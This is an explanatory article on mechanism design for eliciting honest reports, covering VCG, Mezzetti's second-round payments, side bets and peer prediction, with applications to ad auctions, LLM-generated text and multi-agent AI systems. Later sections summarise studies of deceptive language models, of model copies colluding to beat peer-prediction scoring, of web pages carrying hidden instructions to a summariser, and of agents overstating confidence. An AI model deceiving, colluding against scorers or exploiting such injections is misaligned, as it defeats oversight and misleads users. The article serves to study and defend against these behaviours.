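The best number of units to rent is the expected demand plus the average of the two firms' preferred margins. Firm A wants a margin of 1 and firm B wants none. The public forecast of demand is 2, but A's agent has data that raise it to 3, so the firms should rent 3.5 units. A would prefer 4 and B would prefer 3.

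If the revised forecast of 3 were public, A's margin would be the only secret, and VCG payments would work. Moving the capacity from 3 to 3.5 causes B a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, so A would pay 0.25. In general, A would pay a quarter of its squared margin. But if the forecast has to come from A's agent, the agent can avoid this payment by reporting an expected demand of 4 and claiming that A wants no margin. The firms then rent the 4 units A wants, and A pays nothing.

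If A's margin of 1 were public and only the forecast were secret, a different payment would work. Charging A 1 per unit of capacity would make it choose half a unit less than it would if capacity were free, which is the best choice for the two firms together. But the price has to match the margin, because if A actually wanted no margin, the same price would lead its agent to understate demand by half a unit.

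No payment can make A report both its expected demand and the margin it wants truthfully. Suppose one A expects demand of 3 and wants a margin of 1, while another expects demand of 3.5 and wants no margin. The best capacity is 3.5 for both, so both must pay the same, or whichever pays more would submit the other's report. The first A would like more capacity and will exaggerate unless each extra unit has a price of 1. The second already has the capacity it wants, so the price of an extra unit must be 0, or it would report less. But both face the same price list at a capacity of 3.5, where the price of an extra unit can't be both 1 and 0.

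### Mezzetti's second round of reports

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, got around the impossibility by separating the decision from the payment. The mechanism chooses the allocation first and settles payments only after the agents observe their payoffs from it. The working paper behind this article, Mezzetti (2003), *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, gives an example in which firm 1 privately knows both the quantity of oil in a tract, q, and its own fixed cost, c. The tract is worth 2q − c to firm 1 and q to firm 2, so firm 1 should drill if q is greater than c.

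| Oil (q) | Firm 1's cost (c) | Value to firm 1 | Value to firm 2 | Who should drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | firm 1 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | firm 2 |

Firm 1 has to win in the first row and lose in the second, although the tract is worth more to it in the second. By the monotonicity theorem, no payments based on its report alone can make it honest. Mezzetti's mechanism works as follows:

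1. Firm 1 reports q and c.
2. The tract goes to the firm with the higher computed value.
3. If firm 2 gets the tract, it drills and reports its profit before transfers.
4. Firm 1 receives the profit that firm 2 reported. Firm 2 pays the q that firm 1 reported, whatever profit it reports itself.

If firm 2 reports its profit honestly, firm 1 earns 2q − c when it drills and q when firm 2 does. Firm 1 therefore wants the better driller to win, which an honest report ensures. In the second row, firm 1 earns 1.9 by giving up the tract but would earn only 1.8 by lying to keep it. If both firms are honest, the two transfers cancel and neither firm loses by taking part.

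The general version pays each agent the sum of the profits that all the others report. An agent's own profit plus this payment equals the total value, so the agent does best when the mechanism picks the best allocation. To recover the money, the designer can charge each agent the highest total profit the others could have earned under any decision and any signal that agent might have had. The agent's report can't change this charge. The mechanism reaches the best allocation for any value functions and for signals of any dimension. Honesty is best for each agent whatever the signals turn out to be, but only if the others are honest too, so it is an ex post equilibrium and not a dominant strategy. Profits may depend partly on luck if agents care only about their average earnings, because the others' reported profits then need to be right only on average.

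An agent that earns the total value also has the right incentive to buy information. If a test costs 2 and would raise the value of the allocation by 3, the agent gains 1 by buying it, even if most of the improvement goes to its rivals. Mezzetti contrasts this with an earlier result by Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki, who showed that mechanisms that use only reports lead agents to acquire too much or too little information, even under single-crossing.

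Later reports can also expose lies directly. In Mezzetti's "shoot the liar" mechanism, the winner of an auction pays the item's full value to them, as computed from the bidders' reports, and then reports what it turned out to be worth. If the two values differ, the loser pays a large fine. In the painting example with β = 0.5, suppose bidder 1 has a signal of 10 and bidder 2 has a signal of 6 but reports 5. The computed value is 12.5, but bidder 1 discovers that the painting is worth 13, so bidder 2 pays the fine. If the fine is large enough, both bidders report honestly and the seller collects the painting's entire value.

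### Objections to the second round

Both mechanisms depend on reports from agents whose own payments don't depend on what they report. Firm 2's payment can't vary with the profit it reports, or it would report whichever profit cost it least. So firm 2 is indifferent between reporting 1.9 and reporting 0. If it even slightly prefers a poorer competitor, it reports 0, and firm 1 gets nothing for giving up the tract. Firm 1, expecting this, lies to keep the tract. In the other mechanism, the winning bidder can trigger a rival's fine at no cost to itself.

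A designer could break the tie by fining an agent whose reported profit differs from the profit that the first reports imply. But this would also penalize honest agents whose profits depend partly on luck. Nath and colleagues make honesty strictly best in both rounds in a setting where a planner repeatedly assigns tasks to teams, such as a hospital sending scans to outside specialists. Their result requires that each selected agent's payoff depend only on the types of those selected, that unselected agents get nothing, and that the planner keep the first reports secret.

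Jehiel and Moldovanu raised a further objection in 2005, which Bergemann and colleagues report. Agents may perceive their payoffs noisily and subjectively, and outsiders may be unable to verify the payoffs they report. Payoffs can also depend on later effort. If firm 2 drills carelessly, it reduces both its own profit and the payment to firm 1, which has no control over the drilling.

The parties may also be unwilling to participate. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one buyer and one seller in which a mechanism of Mezzetti's type is truthful and efficient but never guarantees that both sides want to trade.

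### Payments computed from data

If a platform can observe the relevant facts itself, it doesn't need a second round of reports. Bergemann and colleagues call their version the data-driven VCG mechanism:

1. Each agent reports its preference type and its signal.
2. The designer combines the signals into a forecast of the state and chooses the decision with the highest expected total payoff.
3. After the decision, data arrive that give the designer an estimate of the true state.
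4. The designer puts this estimate and the reported preferences into the payoff functions. Each agent pays the difference between what the others would have got from the decision made without it and what they get from the actual decision.

This is the VCG payment from the first section, with the later estimate replacing the state the agents reported. A's report affects its payment only through the decision. It can no longer change the demand figure used to calculate how much the decision harmed or helped B.

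In the capacity example, the firms rent 3.5 units, but would have rented 2 without A's data and wishes. If demand turns out to be 3, B's loss is 0.25 instead of 1, so A receives 0.75. A's data add 1 to this payment because they raise expected demand from 2 to 3, and without them B would have been short by a full unit. A's margin of 1 subtracts 0.25 because it moves the capacity half a unit away from what B wants.

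The table shows some alternatives for A when demand is 3.

| A's report | Capacity | A's loss from the capacity | A's payment | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| demand 3, margin 1 (honest) | 3.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| demand 4, margin 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| demand 3, margin 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| demand 2, margin 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

If A disguises its margin as demand, it still gets the capacity it wants but now loses the entire reward for its data. A does even worse if its agent invents news. If A's data gave no reason to change the forecast of 2 and the agent reported 3 anyway, the firms would still rent 3.5 units. With demand at 2, A would pay 2.25 for moving the capacity so far from what B needs.

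In the example, the designer pays out 0.5 more in rewards than it collects. B pays 0.25, because its wishes keep the capacity half a unit below what A wants. B could cover the shortfall, since it loses 0.5 including its payment and would have lost 1 without A's data. But a charge based on B's own report could give B a reason to lie.

Unlike in Mezzetti's mechanism, the designer needs information only about the common state, not about anyone's actual profit. But the designer must know how payoffs depend on the state and on preferences, and everyone must know how the later data depend on the state.

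### Exact and approximate estimates

If the data fully reveal the state, honesty is exactly optimal for any payoff functions of this kind. Bergemann and colleagues prove this for posterior equilibrium, a counterpart of ex post truthfulness for when the state is still uncertain.

Honesty is also exactly optimal if payoffs are linear in the state and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. The errors then average to zero in the payments too, so a single noisy measurement can be enough. The payoffs in the capacity example aren't linear, because they involve the square of demand, but that square is the same whatever capacity the firms choose, so it doesn't affect A's choice of report. When A is honest, it pays 8.25 minus 3 times the estimated demand. If demand is 3 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4, A pays 2.25 or receives 3.75, so on average it receives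 the same 0.75.

In other cases, noise distorts the incentives. Suppose a dataset of quality ω is worth ω² to B and 9.6 to A, and only A knows the quality and its own value. If ω is 3, A should get the dataset, since it is worth only 9 to B. But if the later estimate of ω is equally likely to be 2 or 4, its square averages 10, so the mechanism credits A with 10 on average for letting B have the data. A's agent therefore gains 0.4 on average by overstating the quality so that B wins.

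More data reduce this gain. If the estimate is the average of 100 independent measurements with errors of the same size, its square averages 9.01, and A has no reason to lie at a value of 9.6. Bergemann and colleagues prove this more generally for consistent estimators, which converge on the true state as data accumulate. Under regularity conditions on the payoffs, the most any agent can gain by lying shrinks to zero. With a further technical condition, it shrinks at essentially the same rate as the estimate's error.

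The guarantee therefore depends on how the data improve, because accumulating measurements doesn't shrink a systematic error. If the measured demand in the capacity example were always 0.5 too high, A would do best to push the capacity from 3.5 to 3.75, which would gain it 0.125. For an error of 0.1, the gain falls to 0.005, which may be too small to justify the effort of working out how to lie.

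### Advertisements and clicks

Online advertising has long used payments of this kind. Bergemann and colleagues consider a single advertising slot. An advertiser's preference type is its value per click, and the state is the click rate, the share of viewers who click. Advertisers know something about both. A platform can charge per impression (each time the advertisement is shown) or per click.

Suppose the slot's click rate is the same for any advertisement, only A knows that rate, and B values a click at 1.5. The slot should go to whoever values a click more.

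| A's value per click | Click rate | Value to A of 1,000 impressions | Value to B of 1,000 impressions | Who should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 20 | 15 | A |
| 1.2 | 5% | 60 | 75 | B |

A must not get the slot at the signals where the slot is worth more to it, so no price per impression based on its reports can make A report honestly. A price of 1.5 per click can, because A gains 0.5 per click if its value per click is 2 and loses 0.3 if that value is 1.2, whatever the click rate is. This is a data-driven VCG payment, because the share of viewers who click is an unbiased estimate of the click rate, and the value of a click doesn't depend on that rate.

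If each advertisement has its own click rate, payments per click no longer ensure truthful reports. The VCG charge for A is what B's advertisement would have earned, which depends on B's click rate, while a payment per click rises with the clicks on A's advertisement. To turn the charge into a payment per click, the platform has to divide it by A's click rate. If that rate comes from A's report, A can lower its payment per click by overstating the rate.

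Suppose both advertisers value a click at 1, and the true click rates are 2% for A and 3% for B. B should win, because 1,000 impressions are worth 20 to A and 30 to B. If A reports a rate of 6%, the platform computes a value of 60 for A and gives it the slot. The platform charges A 30/60 = 0.5 per click, so that the 60 predicted clicks would bring in the 30 that B has lost. But A gets only 20 clicks, so it pays 10 and gains 10. Paying per click thus gives advertisers a reason to report honestly how attractive the slot is, but not how attractive their own advertisement is.

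### Text that several firms want to influence

The other application is text written by a language model on a platform where content providers pay to influence the answers. In some auctions for generated text, the providers have only preferences about the answer, but here they also know something that could make it better. A hotel chain may want the answer to recommend its hotels, but it may also know that people who ask a certain question usually travel with small children.

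The platform starts from a reference model, which represents the answers it would give without the providers. It then chooses the probabilities of possible answers to maximise the providers' total expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In one version, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each provider's payment includes the change it causes in this penalty.

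Suppose the reference model would recommend the chain's hotel half the time, no other provider is involved, and a recommendation is worth 1 to the chain. With a weight of 1 on the penalty, the best probability of a recommendation is about 73%. The chain's expected reward rises by 0.23, and it pays 0.11. If the chain pretended a recommendation was worth 3, the probability would rise to 95%, but the chain would pay 0.50 for an expected gain of 0.45.

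Unlike a wish to influence users, the chain's knowledge of them can lower its payment. After the answer appears, the platform can see whether users click on suggested links, how long they stay and what they ask next. The payment falls if these data show that the chain's information also made the answer better for the other providers, just as A's data earned it a reward in the capacity example. With the penalty added, the mechanism is still exactly or approximately truthful under the same conditions as before. The 2025 conference version by Bergemann and colleagues keeps both the impossibility result and the mechanism.

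Those conditions are harder to meet for text than for advertisements. In the model, each prompt is a separate mechanism design problem, and a rare prompt may produce only a click or two. To get more data, the platform would have to pool different prompts and assume that their users want the same things. Clicks and reading time are also imperfect measures of what users want. A confusing answer may keep users on the page longer than a clear one, and collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of error.

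### Data that agents can change and facts that never come to light

Payments based on later data give agents a reason to influence the data. In the capacity example, A pays 8.25 minus 3 times the estimated demand, so each extra unit of measured demand lowers its payment by 3. If its software can send a few pointless requests to the shared machines at low cost, A does best by reporting honestly and then inflating the measurement. In the click auction, fake clicks would raise the winner's bill without bringing it any customers, so a rival might have a reason to generate them. Bergemann and colleagues assume that how the data depend on the state is common knowledge, and their proofs don't cover an agent that can secretly change that relationship.

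The decision can also affect what the data show. Firms that rent too little capacity may see only that all of it was in use, not how much more they needed. The estimate is then least reliable when the decision was most mistaken. An agent's report can also affect the estimate by influencing the decision.

Knowing the state isn't enough if one agent's payoff depends directly on another's preferences. Suppose a dataset is worth 7 to B, but A would use it to build a product that costs B half of what the data are worth to A. If the data are worth 20 to A, A should have them, because 20 − 10 exceeds 7. With an honest report, A pays 7 + 10 = 17. If A's agent claims the data are worth only 14, A still wins but pays 7 + 7 = 14. Estimating the dataset's quality wouldn't reveal this lie, because the damage to B depends on what A wants to do with the data. A fixed price of 14 would give A no reason to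 lie in this simple case, but no such price is available in general when preferences and facts are both private. Mezzetti's mechanism can handle such cases because B reports the damage after suffering it, though B gains nothing by reporting it accurately.

Sometimes the designer never observes the outcome, or observes it too late to affect the payments. A buyer may never learn whether the dataset it bought was better than the one it turned down, and a firm that owes money for a bad forecast may have closed by the time anyone can check the forecast. The designer then has to accept one of the approximate mechanisms from the previous section or compare the agents' reports with one another.

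## Payments based on how reports agree

Even if nobody ever observes the truth, a seller can compare the agents' reports. Two agents that have tested the same dataset will usually find similar things, so each can use its own finding to predict what the other will report. A payment that depends on the other agent's report can therefore ensure that an agent earns less on average if it lies, even if nobody can show that any particular report was false.

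### Crémer and McLean's side bets

In version 2 of the dataset case, where the data are worth 2s + 2 to A and 3s to B, no payments based on A's report alone could achieve the best allocation. Now suppose that the quality is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and that A's agent knows which. B's agent has run a cruder test that agrees with A's 80% of the time. The seller gives the dataset to A if A reports 1 and to B if A reports 3, and charges the winner the data's full value to it, calculated from A's report. Each agent must also take a side bet, receiving 2 if the reports agree and paying 8 if they differ.

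An honest agent breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 8 = 0. If the agent lies, the reports agree only 20% of the time, and it loses 0.8 · 8 − 0.2 · 2 = 6 on average.

| A's finding | A's report | Value of the data minus the price | Side bet, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 − 4 = 4 | −6 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 (honest) | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
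| 1 | 3 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

B has no reason to lie either, because its report affects only the bets. In the earlier impossibility proof, any given report cost A the same amount whatever A had found. Here the cost depends on what A found, because A's finding changes what it expects B to report. For example, reporting a quality of 1 costs A an average of 4 if it found 1 and 10 if it found 3.

The seller also collects the entire value of the best allocation. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) gives the exact conditions under which an auction can earn a seller as much on average as if the seller knew what each bidder was willing to pay. For Bayes-Nash honesty, the condition is convex independence, which means that no finding leads to beliefs about the rivals that are a weighted average of the beliefs from other findings. It fails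 if A has three possible findings that lead it to expect B to report "good" with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, because 0.5 is the average of 0.2 and 0.8. A bet's average value changes in a straight line with that probability, so a bet that is fair at 0.5 and loses money at 0.2 must make money at 0.8.

*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) notes that, with finitely many signals, the existence of these bets follows from the separating hyperplane theorem. Each finding corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the rivals' reports given that finding. The bet corresponds to a plane that passes through the honest agent's point and leaves all the other points on the losing side. A seller that wants honesty but not the whole profit needs only that different findings lead to different beliefs about the rivals' reports. It can then pay each agent for predicting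 those reports, using a proper scoring rule with large enough payments.

### What the bets require

Weaker correlation requires larger bets. If the two tests agreed only 51% of the time, a fair bet that cost a liar 6 on average would pay 147 when the reports agreed and lose 153 when they differed, even though the dataset is worth at most 9. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites a proof that full extraction fails if agents are risk-averse or have limited liability. In the example, if A could lose no more than 5 on a bet, a fair bet would cost a liar at most 3.75 on average, which is less than the 4 it gains by lying. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) names budget constraints, collusion and competition as further obstacles. It also describes the original results as a puzzle, because they suggest that private information is often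 worth nothing to the agent that has it.

A bet that is fair under the true distribution can also look unfair to an agent with different beliefs. If A believes that the tests agree only 70% of the time, it expects to lose 1 on the bet by being honest, so it declines to take part. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) reports that critics say the seller's heavy reliance on the exact distribution violates Wilson's principle, the view that a mechanism should not depend on details its designer is unlikely to know.

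Convex independence holds for almost all distributions in the usual models, but Heifetz and Neeman (2006) showed in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that this result depends on considering a nonconvex family of distributions. An important question is whether an agent's beliefs about the others determine its own preferences. If A's profit from the data could vary without changing what A expects B to report, then two versions of A with different profits would place the same value on any given bet on B's report, so no such bet could distinguish them.

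The bets also give agents a reason to find out what their rivals know. Laohakunakorn studies this possibility in auctions. Suppose A finds a quality of 3 but learns that B's agent will report 1. A now loses 8 if it reports honestly, but earns 4 on the data and 2 on the bet if it lies. Guarantees like ex post truthfulness remove this motive, which is one reason Bergemann and colleagues favour them.

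In version 2, a seller that always licenses to A needs no distribution and loses at most a ninth of the best value, so the main reason to use side bets is revenue. Side bets are more attractive in the earlier example, where a deterministic truthful rule achieved 2 out of a possible 1,000. There A gains only 1 by lying, so with tests that agree 80% of the time, a bet with a possible loss of less than 2 would keep A honest. The size of the bet depends on how much the agent can gain by lying, not on how much the lie harms everyone else.

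### When one report matters little

An agent whose report rarely changes the decision has little to gain from lying. In *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, McLean and Postlewaite (2002) introduced informational size as a measure of this influence. It is roughly how far an agent's signal is likely to move the overall estimate once everyone else's signals are known. They showed that the conflict between honesty and efficiency becomes arbitrarily small as agents become informationally small. In *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, McLean and Postlewaite (2013) showed that small changes to VCG payments are enough to make informationally small agents honest.

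Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be good or poor, several agents test it independently, and each test is right 80% of the time. The buyer follows the majority. An agent's lie can change the decision only if the others are evenly split, and the change would be worth at most 8 to the agent's firm. The buyer pays each agent a bonus if its report matches that of another randomly chosen agent. Two independent tests agree 68% of the time, so lying lowers the chance of a bonus from 68% to 32%.

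| Number of agents | Chance that one report is decisive | Most a lie gains on average | Bonus needed | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 2.56 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| 11 | 2.6% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 4.4 |
| 21 | 0.2% | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.64 |

The total cost falls even though more agents receive a bonus. This works only if the agents all know about the same thing. The economist William Zame contrasts this case with a market in which each seller knows the quality of a different used car. A seller's misreport is then certain to change the conclusion drawn from all the reports, because nobody else has information about that seller's car.

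AI agents that share a model or training data can easily be informationally small. If ten copies have already reported, an eleventh adds almost nothing, and a tiny bonus will make it report honestly. But the buyer also learns less from such agents than from independent ones. If eleven independent reports are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. If the eleven agents all make the same mistakes, their reports always agree, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

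Payments for agreement can't distinguish a shared error from a shared observation, because both make reports equally predictable. They also penalise an agent that catches the error. If one copy of a model notices that the whole group has misread a file format, it expects the others to report "good", so it will probably lose its bonus if it reports "poor". A buyer that wants agreement to be good evidence has to choose agents with different models and data, but each agent's report then matters more, and the buyer has to pay more to keep it honest.

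### Peer prediction and its other equilibria

Peer prediction uses the same correlation to reward agents for informative reports. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. In a simple version, the mechanism uses an agent's report and the known correlation to forecast how likely a peer is to report each possible finding. It then scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule.

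If the agent's test and the peer's test agree 80% of the time, the mechanism turns a report of "good" into a forecast that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.8. Under the Brier score, the agent earns 0.96 if the peer agrees and 0.36 if not. When the peer is honest, an honest agent averages 0.84 and a liar 0.48. Honesty is an equilibrium because an agent who expects an honest peer believes the forecast that an honest report produces.

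If the peer always says "good", however, the agent's best reply is to say "good" too, whatever it found. Both agents then earn 0.96 every time, more than they would by being honest, and neither needs to run a test. Paying 1 for simple agreement has the same flaw, and it can also lead an agent to misreport when its peer is honest. If 90% of datasets are good and each test is right 80% of the time, an agent that finds a dataset poor should still expect an honest peer to report "good" with a probability of about 0.62, so it will report "good" as well. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a reviewer who calls a weak paper acceptable because most colleagues will.

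One remedy is to use many tasks and score the two agents by how often their reports on the same task agree, minus how often their reports on different tasks agree. If both findings are equally common and the tests agree 80% of the time, honest agents score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while agents that always say "good" score 1 − 1 = 0.

This still doesn't rule out every form of collusion. Suppose two agents report "good" whenever a file name starts with a letter from A to M, and "bad" otherwise. They agree every time on the same task and about half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5. The usual proofs exclude this strategy by assuming that reports depend only on the agents' signals about the task. That assumption is less safe for copies of one language model than for strangers, because the copies might react to the same irrelevant features without communicating.

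Most of these guarantees also concern the average score, but many contracts pay a bonus only above a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues show that such a bonus can reward lying under the peer truth serum, a mechanism that pays more for agreement on rarer reports. In the example where 90% of datasets are good, a test finds a dataset poor 26% of the time. Agreement on "poor" therefore pays 1/0.26 = 3.85, and agreement on "good" pays 1.35. An honest agent averages 1.17, and one that always says "poor" averages 1. But the honest agent gets the top payment on only 10% of datasets, while the agent that always says "poor" gets it on 26%. If only the top payment earns a bonus, an agent does best by always saying "poor".

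Zhang and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in which honesty gives at least as high a chance of reaching every possible score as any other strategy, so any agent that prefers higher scores does at least as well by being honest. One way to do this is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize, but this makes payments noisier and less responsive to effort. For tasks with two possible answers, they propose fixing in advance how often each answer may appear in an agent's reports and randomly flipping any excess, which removes the gain from overusing the common answer. Chen and colleagues obtain the same guarantee for rankings by rewarding agreement on each pair of items. They assume that no item is favoured in advance and that each agent is more likely to rank a pair correctly than not.

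### Scoring language models without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant, the source, earns

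log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the source earns log 3, or about 1.1. A source that always gives the same answer scores zero, because an answer that everyone expects can't become more predictable.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any model more on average. The second theorem allows beliefs to differ by a limited amount, but it requires many participants and experts whose beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies.

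The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. With an expert of only 135 million parameters, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than scores from a judge, a model that rates each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The participants were four copies of one model, with one instructed to deceive, so a large and varied pool like the one in the second theorem can't explain the success.

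A separate test measured how well the scores for individual answers correlated with correctness. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with small experts, and judging did better with large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on the source, which increases the difference between a helpful source and a misleading one. In their main deception tests, judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

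The pattern is less consistent for particular pairs of models. An expert with 360 million parameters scored an honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above a deceptive copy on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions with copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

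Collusion was also a problem in practice. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models generally still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were.

### Choosing sources for a summary

Search engines increasingly answer questions with a summary of several web pages, so a page's author may gain from misleading the model that writes the summary. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, which appeared at a 2026 machine learning conference, score the pages before the summary is written:

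1. The system splits the sources into two random groups.
2. A language model summarises each group and breaks the summary into single claims.
3. For each claim, a model records whether each source in the other group supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. No source can therefore influence the claims used to judge it.
4. A source's score is its rate of agreement with other sources on the same claim minus its rate of agreement across different claims.
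5. The final summary uses only sources with scores above a threshold.

The reward is a place in the summary instead of money. A source's average score is

2π(1 − π) · α · η · Γ

where π is the chance that a claim is true, α is the share of claims the source addresses, and η is its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. Γ is the average of α · η among the other sources. Misstating what it knows lowers a source's η, so honesty maximises its average score.

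The proof assumes that claims are independent and equally likely to be true, that the other sources are informative on average, and that sources make errors independently of each other. Near-duplicate pages violate the last assumption, so Jiang and colleagues suggest removing them first. The main guarantee also needs many claims. Suppose a source addresses every claim and has an η of 0.6, Γ is 0.5, and half the claims are true. Their formula then requires about 9,600 claims to guarantee that misstating a quarter of its positions gains the source no more than a tenth of the value of being included. The bound is cautious, but few web summaries contain nearly that many claims.

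The factor π(1 − π) also makes a source's score depend on how many of the claims are true. The same source scores 0.15 on average if half are true but only 0.03 if 95% are, which is below the main experiments' threshold of 0.06. A fixed threshold could therefore exclude honest sources when nearly everything the others say is true.

The main experiments used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote seven sources for each question: four faithful paraphrases of a reference text, one short but correct answer, one deceptive page, and one page with hidden instructions to the summariser. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran the scoring and wrote the summaries. The table also includes a test on 43 questions with real web pages, to some of which the researchers added hidden instructions.

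| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval | Correct answers, real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% | 46.3% |
| Prompt to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Keep only claims most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Scoring sources first | 72.3% | 77.1% | 65.9% |

The gains are large, but the main setup favours the method because four of the seven sources paraphrase the same correct text and are therefore bound to agree. On the real pages, deceptive sources scored 0.047 on average, only slightly below the 0.049 of the lowest-scoring group of truthful sources. Pages with hidden instructions scored only 0.021, so the method detected them much better than it detected ordinary falsehoods.

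Jiang and colleagues also tested a bloc of four sources that contradicted every claim, against two truthful sources and one with hidden instructions. Scoring by majority agreement gave the bloc the highest scores and got 9.5% of the answers right. Their method, with a lower threshold of 0.01, gave the bloc almost zero and got 74.2% right. However, a bloc that contradicts everything is easy for the method to score low, because subtracting agreement across claims cancels any constant report. Sources that all repeat one detailed false story support some claims and contradict others in the same pattern, so they can earn high scores. Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten sources say one thing and one says another, their method provides no basis for preferring the one.

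### When the agent has a stake in the decision

Jiang and colleagues assume that a source cares only about being included and about the effort of checking its facts. A source that profits when readers believe a false claim has another reason to lie, and the payment for honesty has to outweigh it.

Suppose an agent finds a dataset poor, but its firm would gain 50 if the buyer believed it was good. The buyer pays the Brier-based peer prediction score from the earlier example, multiplied by b. If the agent's test agrees with its peer's 80% of the time, lying costs the agent (0.84 − 0.48) · b = 0.36b on average, so b must be above 139 to outweigh the gain of 50. At b = 140, an honest agent receives about 118 on average, more than twice what its firm would gain from the lie. If the tests agree only 60% of the time, lying costs 0.04b, so b must be above 1,250 and the average payment is at least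 950.

The buyer can recover this money by charging a fixed fee for taking part, but the payments then become side bets again. If the tests agree 60% of the time, the agent would win 100 or lose 150 on a report in which its firm has a stake of 50. The buyer also has to know roughly how large the stake is to set b.

No multiplier b is large enough to rule out lying together if the peer has the same stake. At b = 140, two agents that both find the data poor and both report "good" each earn 0.96 · 140 + 50 = 184, compared with an average of 118 for honesty. Raising b also raises the reward for lying together. To break this equilibrium, the buyer needs a peer with no interest in the decision, or an occasional audit of the data to use in place of the peer's report.

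## How AI agents report when a report brings them a benefit

Some AI systems give a task to several language-model agents, ask each one how confident it is in its answer, and use only the few answers with the highest confidence. If an agent or the firm behind it benefits when the system uses its answer, the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when overstating confidence benefits an agent, design payments that remove the motive, and test how language models respond. Their system can check some of the answers afterwards, so it can score agents against the truth instead of against one another.

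### Why small exaggerations pay

Suppose an agent believes with probability q that its answer is right. An honest report leaves it just below the cutoff, and a report of q + d would take it over. The agent gains b if the system uses its answer, and it also receives its Brier score multiplied by a weight η. On average, the two reports earn

honest: η · (1 − q(1 − q))

exaggerated: b + η · (1 − q(1 − q) − d²)

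The agent therefore gains from exaggerating by d whenever b > ηd² and the exaggeration gets its answer used. If b is 0.2 and η is 1, it gains from any such exaggeration of up to 0.44. Raising η to 100 lowers this limit to 0.044. No finite weight η removes the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent can always be close enough to the cutoff that an exaggeration below the limit gets its answer used.

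In the first section's example, the benefit grew smoothly with the forecast, so a larger score made the agent's best exaggeration smaller. With a cutoff, the agent gets the whole benefit as soon as its forecast reaches the cutoff, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero. Agents whose honest forecasts are far below the cutoff may still report them, but those just below it will exaggerate, and their reports are the ones that decide which answers the system uses.

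### Cancelling the benefit

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, has four parts:

1. The platform charges each agent whose answer it uses exactly what this is worth to the agent.
2. It charges each agent the loss its presence causes to the others, a VCG payment computed from the reported confidences.
3. It audits each answer with probability ε, including answers it did not use, and divides what it pays for an audited answer by ε.
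4. For an audited answer, it pays the value of the agent's place if the answer is right, plus η times the Brier score.

The benefit and the charge for it cancel out, which leaves the agent with

(1/ε if audited, otherwise 0) · [x · y + η · S(r, y)] − charge for the others' loss

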